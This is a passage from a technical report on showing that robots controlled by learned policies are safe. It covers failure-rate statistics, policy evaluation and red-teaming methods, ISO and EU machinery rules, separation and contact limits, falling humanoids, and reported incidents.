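For a robot that works continuously, it makes more sense to count failures per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Machinery standards, covered in the next section, limit many protective functions to around one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing a rate below that with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

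A robot has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing the test. One that just meets the target of one dangerous failure per million hours would pass only 5% of the time, and one ten times safer would pass 74% of the time.

Testing one robot therefore cannot establish such rates, so claims at this level need other support. A proof removes the need to count the failures it covers, but not the need to measure how often its assumptions fail, such as how often a person moves faster than the speed assumed in the filter's design.

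If a robot has a stop system on independent hardware, engineers can test it separately from the policy. If the policy creates a dangerous situation at most once in 100 hours, and the stop system fails in at most one of 10,000 such situations, a dangerous failure occurs at most once in a million hours, provided the two failures are unrelated. Supporting the claim about the policy with 95% confidence takes 300 hours without a dangerous situation. Supporting the claim about the stop system with the same confidence takes 30,000 successful test stops, or another 500 hours at one stop a minute. Both claims together then have at least 90% confidence. The two failure rates can't simply be multiplied if one fault, such as the failure of a shared camera, can disable both the policy and the stop system.

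A fleet of a thousand robots running day and night can also collect three million hours in 125 days. The hours can be pooled only if all the robots run the same software and the operator records every failure. People have to work near these robots before anyone knows the failure rate, so they need some other protection until then.

### Testing in new conditions

A failure rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a kitchen, so engineers have to run trials there too. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. With other objects present, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts. With a second red object, it succeeded in four. At 95% confidence, its success rate is at least 64% in the first setting and 3.5% in the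 second. If a user requires a 60% success rate, the trials support using the policy only in the first setting.

Their bound is slightly tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the confidence exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. However, two evaluators with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

To check the method, Vincent and colleagues computed 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 rollouts per bound. Between 90% and 97% of the bounds were correct, close to the intended 95%. It was hard to guess which changes would hurt the policies. Changing the colour of the can and the floor greatly reduced success in one task, while changing the colour of the cube made little difference in another.

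The same work also covers continuous measurements, such as reward. This could be useful for contact force, where the share of unsafe rollouts depends heavily on the chosen limit. With 40 rollouts, the standard bound of this type adds 19 percentage points to the observed share at every limit at once. If 5% of the rollouts exceeded 200 newtons, the true share could be as high as 24%, and the bound would still hold if the engineer later changed the limit.

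All these bounds assume that the rollouts are independent and come from the same conditions. An evaluator breaks this assumption by testing into the evening as the light fades, or by continuing until the results look good.

### Comparing two policies

Engineers comparing two policies, for instance before and after safety training, are especially tempted to stop testing when the results look good. A conventional test keeps its 5% error limit only if they check the data once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If they add trials whenever the result is unclear, each new check adds another chance of a false result. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of wrongly preferring one of two equal policies rises from 5% to about 14%.

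*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two policies that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. STEP spreads a 5% false-positive allowance evenly over the largest number of trials the evaluator is willing to run, so with a limit of 50, each trial adds 0.1%. Before testing begins, a program calculates which pairs of success counts should end the test after each trial, without exceeding this allowance when the policies are equally good.

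In one experiment, a robot folded a towel using two versions of a diffusion policy, one of which had trained for much longer. They succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. The sequential test STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each, or 23 if the evaluator had allowed up to 500. In a comparison of the vision-language-action models Octo and OpenVLA, one succeeded in 68% of 100 trials and the other in 76%, and neither STEP nor the other tests could decide between them. A conventional test would need about 390 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. It would need about 3,700 of each to distinguish a policy that is unsafe in 1% of rollouts from one that is unsafe in 0.5%.

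Recording partial progress instead of only success or failure gives more information per trial. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, the test, called N-SCORE, keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After trial n of both policies, it computes

X_n = X_(n−1) × (1 + ξ (r_1 − r_0)),

where r_1 and r_0 are the scores of the new and the old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when it does and conclude, with a 5% error limit, that the new policy is better. With ξ = 0.5 and a steady lead of 0.4, X grows by a fifth each time and passes 20 after 17 trials of each policy.

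On existing data from 500 trials across five physical tasks, N-SCORE would have needed 286 trials, compared with 376 for STEP, which uses only success and failure. An older method that also uses partial scores would have needed 260, so the saving on these data comes from using partial scores and not from the new test. N-SCORE did better than the older method when comparing four policies, needing 1,419 trials against 1,881.

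### Adding simulated runs to real ones

Simulated rollouts cost little, but their results are biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias by running some situations both in simulation and on the robot. Their method, SureSim, estimates the real score as

average simulated score over all situations + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired situations.

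For example, if the simulated average is 0.70 and the real scores are 0.08 lower on average in the paired situations, the estimate is 0.62. The method also computes an interval that contains the true average with a stated probability, even if the simulator is poor.

One test measured how well a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate could pick up other objects. It used 60 objects both in simulation and on the real robot. Adding 700 objects tested only in simulation reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the physical trials otherwise needed. Each object's real score was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 objects took 300 real rollouts. For π0, the saving was about 20%.

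SureSim did not reduce the amount of real testing needed in a version of the π0 test where simulated and real scores were practically unrelated. The width of its confidence interval depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies, and that difference varies more than the real scores themselves when the simulator does not track reality. Even with a useful simulator, adding more simulated runs eventually stops narrowing the interval.

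The method is also limited for rare events. If 60 paired runs contain no dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures on the robot could still be about 5%, regardless of the simulator results.

### How well simulation predicts real results

The evidence on how well current simulators predict real-world performance is mixed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 rollouts on physical arms. It tests five vision-language-action models, including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, on nine tabletop tasks with changes to appearance, layout, instruction or object. The rank correlation between simulated and physical results, which is 1 when the rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. Swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking of five lowers the correlation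 to 0.9, so even the best simulator got several places wrong.

A small amount of extra training in the best simulator raised its correlation with real results to 0.875, probably because the policies stopped failing on details found only in the simulator. Too much of this training fits a policy to the simulator and hides the policy's real weaknesses. The real rankings are also uncertain because they rest on about 45 rollouts for each policy and kind of change. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of about seven percentage points.

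The simulators also differed in which changes hurt performance the most. On the physical arms, unfamiliar objects hurt it the most, followed by a new layout. Only the best simulator reproduced this order. In another, layout changes hurt performance the most, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness.

Other evaluations report closer agreement between simulated and real results. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated picking scores had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real attempts, though the evidence for opening and closing things was weaker. The company X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 for its own benchmark, *X2Real*. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), simulation ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real arm, with 45 real attempts per policy, but every policy scored higher in simulation.

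A learned video model can also serve as the simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a model that generates the camera images a robot would see as it moves, and people judged whether the task succeeded. This method ranked eight versions of a Google policy correctly, but this time the predicted success rates were too low, so engineers cannot assume that a simulator is biased in a particular direction. A simulator can still help them choose between policies when its success rates are wrong, because a constant error does not affect the ranking.

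### Searching for failures

A program can search for conditions in which a policy fails instead of sampling conditions at random. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) presents Q-DEG, which varies the settings of a physics simulator and uses the outcome of each run to guide its next choices. It also compares the policy's internal representations of the scenes to keep the scenes varied, because the search could otherwise return many versions of the same failure. Q-DEG produces a map of success rates over many different scenes. The researchers applied it to three vision-language-action models in the LIBERO simulator, then trained the models further on the models' successful runs from the search. They report better robustness than with other search methods, including after transfer to a real robot.

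*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for slight deformations that make a policy fail on an object it could originally handle. For grasping, this caused severe failures in fewer rounds when a vision-language model chose which points on the object to move than when the points were chosen by hand. For a policy that opens drawers, moving points chosen by hand caused almost complete failure immediately.

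A search does not give a failure rate, because it tests difficult conditions far more often than they occur in use. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common a condition is. Suppose a certain cluttered arrangement of objects occurs in one of 10,000 runs, and the policy fails in 30 of 100 simulated runs with it. This condition contributes 0.3 × 0.0001, or 0.003%, to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need about 33,000 runs on average to encounter one such failure. The calculation depends on the simulator and the estimated frequency, and it leaves out conditions that the search could not vary, such as a person's behaviour.

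### What developers and evaluators report

Published figures for generative policies on physical robots mostly measure speed and completed work. The table lists some from 2026. The robotics company Positronic runs the PhAIL leaderboard with the cloud provider Nebius to test other developers' models. The PhAIL figures come from *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), and *Introducing PhAIL* describes the method. The humanoid robot figures are the manufacturers' own, as reported in techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* and Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub*.

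| Robot and task | Who measured | Amount of testing | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moving items between bins, four open models | PhAIL | Hundreds of runs per model | Best model: 5% of human throughput | About every 4 minutes |
| Small arm placing objects, best of five systems | *SO-101 Bench* | 45 attempts | 29 successes | Not reported |
| Figure humanoids sorting packages | Figure AI | 64 hours, 80,000 packages | About 1,250 packages an hour | No remote control; other help not reported |
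| 45 Robotera humanoids feeding parcels at a China Post centre | Robotera | Less than three months | Over 1,500 parcels an hour per robot | Not reported |

PhAIL gives the clearest picture of reliability because the operator does not know which model is running and the models' developers do not run the tests. At one assist every four minutes, a robot would need 15 an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour shift. Most assists probably involve missed or dropped items rather than danger, so the assist rate is a poor measure of injury risk.

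The best system in *SO-101 Bench* uses a language model to plan and a learned policy to grasp. It succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts, so its true success rate could be between about 50% and 77%. The grasping policy alone succeeded 24 times, and the difference may be due to chance.

Results depend on how evaluators count interventions. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes running the robot for a fixed time, typically an hour, and counting an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator stops it. This catches errors that build up over many repetitions, which trials that each start from a fresh set-up would miss. However, an hour gives only a rough estimate of the intervention rate. If the robot needs help 15 times in that hour, its long-run average could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 times an hour.

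Figure AI broadcast its test live, so viewers could see robots misjudge grips and drop bags, but the company's totals do not include an error rate. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that the robots can reset themselves when stuck, and that another robot can take over from one that needs maintenance. Total output can therefore stay high while individual robots fail. The packages circulated in a loop inside the company's own building, which is easier than a warehouse with new goods every day. Epoch AI finds that most robot demonstrations use systems fine-tuned for particular tasks and settings, and advises against assuming that the skills transfer to other tasks and settings.

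During the broadcast, an employee stepped within reach of a working robot to put a name tag on it. techAU saw this as a sign of great confidence in the robot's safety systems. At 95% confidence, one visit without an injury is compatible with an injury rate of up to 95% per visit. Even if nothing dangerous happened in the whole 64 hours, the rate of dangerous failures could be as high as one every 21 hours.

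The larger Robotera fleet of 45 robots could have worked at most about 97,000 hours in three months, which is 3% of the three million needed for the million-hour claim. Boston Dynamics has a much longer record with Stretch, a warehouse robot that unloads boxes. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), the fleet handles about 800,000 boxes a week. The article does not describe Stretch as using a generative policy, so its record cannot be assumed to apply to one. To use the 50 million boxes as evidence about safety, the company would also have to publish the robots' working hours and every dangerous failure.

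## Safety standards, law and the independent stop system

A developer who cannot run a learned policy for three million hours needs another way to protect the people beside the robot. Machine builders had this problem long before generative models, because testing also misses errors in ordinary robot programs. They solved it with a separate, much simpler system that detects people and can stop the robot whatever the planner commands, so the safety argument does not depend on the planner.

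A laser scanner could cover a zone around the sorting table. When someone enters the zone, the scanner signals a safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program. The controller orders the motor drives to brake and then cuts their power. The scanner and the controller each have two channels that check each other, so a fault in one channel stops the robot. The policy has no connection to these parts, so it cannot delay or cancel a stop.

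TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly.

### Performance levels

A safety function is one protective task of the control system, such as stopping the arm when someone enters the zone. ISO 13849-1 grades each function's reliability with a performance level from a to e. It defines the levels by the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning a fault that leaves the function unable to act when needed. A related standard, IEC 62061, grades the same functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

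| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst rate permitted, about | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one in 10,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 100,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one in 330,000 hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in a million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in ten million hours | 3 |

Engineers calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts, the number of channels and the share of faults that self-tests find. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test finds any fault. Both channels then fail on the same day at a rate of about (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is low enough for level e. But if 2% of faults disable both channels at once, as overheating might, those faults add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function reaches only level d. For the same reason,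 a second camera that feeds the same neural network adds little protection.

A stop function that meets level d can still fail dangerously. At the worst rate the level permits, the chance of this is 16% over 20 years of continuous running, or about 175,000 hours. Such a failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anyone notices the fault. The rate covers hardware faults but not software errors, for which the standards prescribe a careful development process. The rate also doesn't account for a zone that is too small, or a hand that reaches in above the scanner's beam.

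The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required level d for practically all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition instead assigns each function a default level. The default is level d for a protective stop, which a device such as the scanner triggers, and for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. It is level c for the emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. A designer can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

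### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum distance at which the robot has to start stopping. Let v_h be the person's speed and v_r the robot's, T_r the reaction time of the sensor and controller, T_s the braking time and B the braking distance. The formula in the specification ISO/TS 15066 is in essence

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

C is how far a body part can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

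Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption in machinery standards. The robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration. Then

- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m,
- the robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes,
- the robot covers 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m while braking.

The sum is 0.89 m before the margins C and Z, which can be as large as the rest. For a scanner that detects legs but not an outstretched arm, designers commonly set C to 0.85 m, which raises the distance to 1.74 m.

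Most of the 0.89 m is the person's own movement, so a short reaction time is important. If the stop had to wait 0.2 seconds for the sorting policy's next action chunk, the distance would grow by 0.52 m to 1.41 m. Without that wait, slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s with the same deceleration would reduce the distance from 0.89 m to 0.31 m. PACS applies the same limits in software, but it would need safety-rated sensors and hardware before it could replace the scanner.

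The assumed walking speed fits a factory better than a home. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop.

### Contact limits

Power and force limiting allows contact with people, so it needs a limit for each part of the body. IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part, from transient contact, which only pushes it aside. Force limits matter for large, blunt surfaces, and pressure limits matter for edges and corners.

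ISO/TS 15066 limits force to 140 newtons on a clamped hand or chest and 280 newtons in a transient contact. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for transient contact. A robot could therefore stay within the 200-newton threshold that Fan and colleagues used in simulation and still exceed the limit for a clamped hand.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a mass m_H on a spring of stiffness k. With m_R for the effective moving mass of the robot,

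v_max = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

In this model, a hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and a chest has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg and the transient limit of 280 newtons, the highest permitted speed is about 1.4 m/s against a hand and 0.6 m/s against a chest. The robot may strike the hand faster because the hand is light and moves out of the way.

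Pressure limits can be much stricter than force limits. When the back of the hand is clamped, the pressure limit is about 190 newtons per square centimetre. A metal edge that touches 0.1 cm² of skin reaches that limit at 19 newtons.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

Part 1 of the standard covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. The new Part 1 (ISO, 2025) adds cybersecurity requirements and divides robots into two classes. Class I is for weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and an annex gives a test for the maximum force they can exert. The control functions of Class I robots usually need only level b, according to IBF Solutions.

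The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, so a designer has to validate the arm together with its gripper, workpiece, task and surroundings. This is awkward for vision-language-action models, which developers sell for their ability to take on new tasks from spoken instructions. Each new task may involve an object, grip or route that the validation did not cover. An engineer can validate a list of permitted tasks and objects, or limits on speed, force and space that hold for any task, but the standard provides no way to validate an open-ended range of applications.

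It also applies only in workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults, so it does not cover homes, shops or restaurants.

IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made both parts harmonised standards in September 2026. A robot built to a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The decision concerns the 2006 machinery directive, which lapses in January 2027, so manufacturers will probably need the Commission to list the standards again under its replacement.

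### Machine learning inside the safety function

A laser scanner detects a leg but cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so it often stops the robot unnecessarily. A camera with a neural network could locate a hand and let the arm keep working a few centimetres away, but the network would then be part of the safety function and would need a performance level.

The usual calculation of a failure rate starts from how often parts break, so it does not cover a network that misses a gloved hand while working exactly as trained. Developers also cannot check the network against a specification, because nobody can define a hand in terms of pixels. They have to rely on testing, and showing that the network meets performance level d takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, under conditions like those of use.

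TR 5469 does not settle how to do this, and it is informative rather than binding, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469* by the certification company Nemko Digital. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. The guidance covers both the use of AI within a safety function and conventional functions that protect people from an AI system, according to *New Work Item Proposal* by BSI, the British standards body. Committee members had until April 2026 to comment on a draft of the examples, according to the ISO/IEC project listing. Until the specification appears, a manufacturer who wants to use a learned component in a safety function has to agree on the evidence with an assessor case by case.

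### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess a few categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these categories cover parts with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", whether sold separately or built into a machine.

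The legal requirements depend on what the learned part does. If a network detects people and triggers the stop, it ensures a safety function, so an outside body has to assess that system. A policy that sorts blocks while a scanner and a safety controller protect people does not ensure a safety function. The scanner and the controller fall into a less strict group, and their manufacturer can generally do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the stop system separate from the planner.

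The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that every trained model qualifies, even if it stops learning before the sale, because its unpredictability comes from the training. Other wording in the regulation fits a narrower reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour and prevent dangerous changes to its settings during a learning phase. Both rules make the most sense for a machine that keeps learning after the sale. Under the narrower reading, a person detector with fixed weights would fall outside the strictest category. Until courts or official guidance settle the question, a manufacturer who relies on that reading risks having to repeat the assessment.

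Further requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- The manufacturer must enable the recording of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.

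An engineer can keep a robot within its permitted space by setting safety-rated limits on joint angles and positions. The task is harder to enforce, because no safety-rated device checks whether the robot is doing what someone asked. When Fei and colleagues asked a vision-language-action model for the tomato sauce, it tended to go for the alphabet soup, a mistake that breaks no limit on position or speed.

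Where relevant, these machines must also communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. A policy that outputs one second of motion at a time has no plan beyond that second to report, unless another component makes one.

A change to a machine counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it then requires new guards, protective devices or stability measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining the sorting policy probably would not qualify if the scanner and speed limits still protect people from any motion of the arm, but it might if the robot started handling knives.

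### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act would originally have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machines, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. A separate proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) concerns digitalisation and common specifications.

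Manufacturers had complained of two overlapping assessments. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company is up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that AI is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards and human judgement, and that its failure can kill.

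The amendment also delays protection by up to a year, because it moved the start of the AI Act's requirements for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. That is also the deadline for the new machinery requirements, which must ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act but which the Commission has yet to adopt. Between January 2027 and their adoption, the rules on self-evolving behaviour are the main ones written specifically for learned robot control.

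### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The independent stop makes an ordinary arm safe by cutting its power, because the brakes then lock and hold the joints in position. But a robot that balances on two legs needs powered motors to stay upright. "It can fall over and crush you," a functional safety engineer told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that appeared in Mint. Some models now weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

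An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 joules when it falls. In the contact model of ISO/TS 15066, the transient limit for the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. If the robot is 1.7 m tall and falls like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s and can hit anyone within 1.7 m. An emergency stop that makes the robot fall therefore creates a danger zone nearly twice as wide as the 0.89 m in the worked example.

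A two-legged robot cannot literally meet all of the Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping, power failure and stability. Once a machine has stopped, its motors must lose their energy supply, unless the operation requires otherwise and the system monitors the standstill. A power failure must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to overturn. A manufacturer who cannot meet an objective with current technology only has to come as close to it as possible. An emergency stop may also trigger protective movements, such as kneeling before the power goes off.

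Kneeling requires a working balance controller, so the stop is no longer simple and separate. The controller becomes part of the safety function, together with the robot's joint sensors, motors and battery. If the controller is a learned network, the developer has to show that it is reliable, as with the camera that detects hands. A fence avoids this problem, and Mint reports that Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

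No published ISO standard covers these robots. According to a proposal on the BSI website, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Mint also gives mid-2028 as the expected publication date. A second part, on integrating the robots into workplaces, will follow.

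Humanoid robots may be working without safety fences before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this within 18 months, by about April 2028. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety and relatively few deal with standards.

### Knives and hot drinks

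The contact limits assume blunt surfaces. A sharp knife can cut skin at a few newtons, far below the 140 newtons the specification allows for a clamped hand, and at speeds far below 250 mm/s. Slowing down gives the person more time to move away but does not make the contact safe. The robot has to keep its distance from people while it holds the blade, or cover the blade whenever it moves.

When a robot carries hot liquid, a sudden stop can itself cause injury. Braking from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², tilts the surface of a drink by about 19 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises by 1.4 cm on one side, and sloshing can raise it further. If the liquid is only 0.5 cm below the rim, the arm cannot brake harder than about 1.2 m/s² without spilling. It then needs 0.8 seconds to stop, which increases the separation distance from 0.89 m to about 2 m. The stop system therefore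 has to account for what the robot is holding or always assume the worst load.

Neither ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) nor the draft standard for balancing robots covers loads that can themselves lead to dangerous situations. Both give molten metal and acids as examples. Whether a pan of boiling water counts as such a load is open to interpretation. The Machinery Regulation does not exclude boiling water, and it also requires that a machine not drop anything it holds when the power fails.

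### What makers announced in 2026

Several companies described their safety systems to the Wall Street Journal at the Automate trade fair in Chicago. The table gives their claims as Mint reports them.

| Company | Claim |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | A safety system for humanoids on its Blackwell chips interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe |
| Fort Robotics | Its controllers combine sensors on the robot and in the workspace, so that the robot has reliable data on where people are |
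| Neura Robotics | Its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and otherwise collapses onto itself |
| Dexmate | Its robots have a wheeled base that holds the heavy parts, and will not fall |
| Cobot | Its wheeled robots move at walking speed and have limited grip strength |

The report gives no performance level or test result for any of these systems. Nvidia's design also departs from the classical arrangement. Its director of robotics said the safety and working parts should exchange information often and in detail. This exchange could prevent many needless stops, but an error in the planner could reach the stop function through any link between the two parts. Without more detail, it is impossible to judge how well Nvidia has separated them.

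Neura's collapse would shrink the danger zone if it works after every kind of fault, including a complete loss of power, but Mint does not report whether it does. Dexmate and Cobot avoid the hazard through their robots' shape, speed and strength. The Machinery Regulation ranks this kind of measure first, ahead of protective devices and warnings.

### Incidents

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by the robots. They did not say how many hours the robots had spent near people, so their statement can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

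Two widely shared videos from 2025 show how such robots can fail. In one, a humanoid lurches towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival in China. In the other, a humanoid hanging from a small crane thrashes its arms and legs while people stand nearby. Some people have suggested that the balance controller was running while the robot's feet were off the floor, a situation its training had not covered, but no investigation has been published to confirm this.

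Mint mentions two more recent cases, a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. One report of the second incident, from June 2026, describes the robot as remotely operated. If so, the incident is weak evidence about learned planners, though a separate system that detected the child and stopped the leg would have helped regardless of who or what controlled the robot. Mint does not say what controlled the dancing robot. Both incidents happened in public settings that ISO 10218 and the draft for balancing robots do not cover. The draft also excludes robots whose travel an operator controls entirely.
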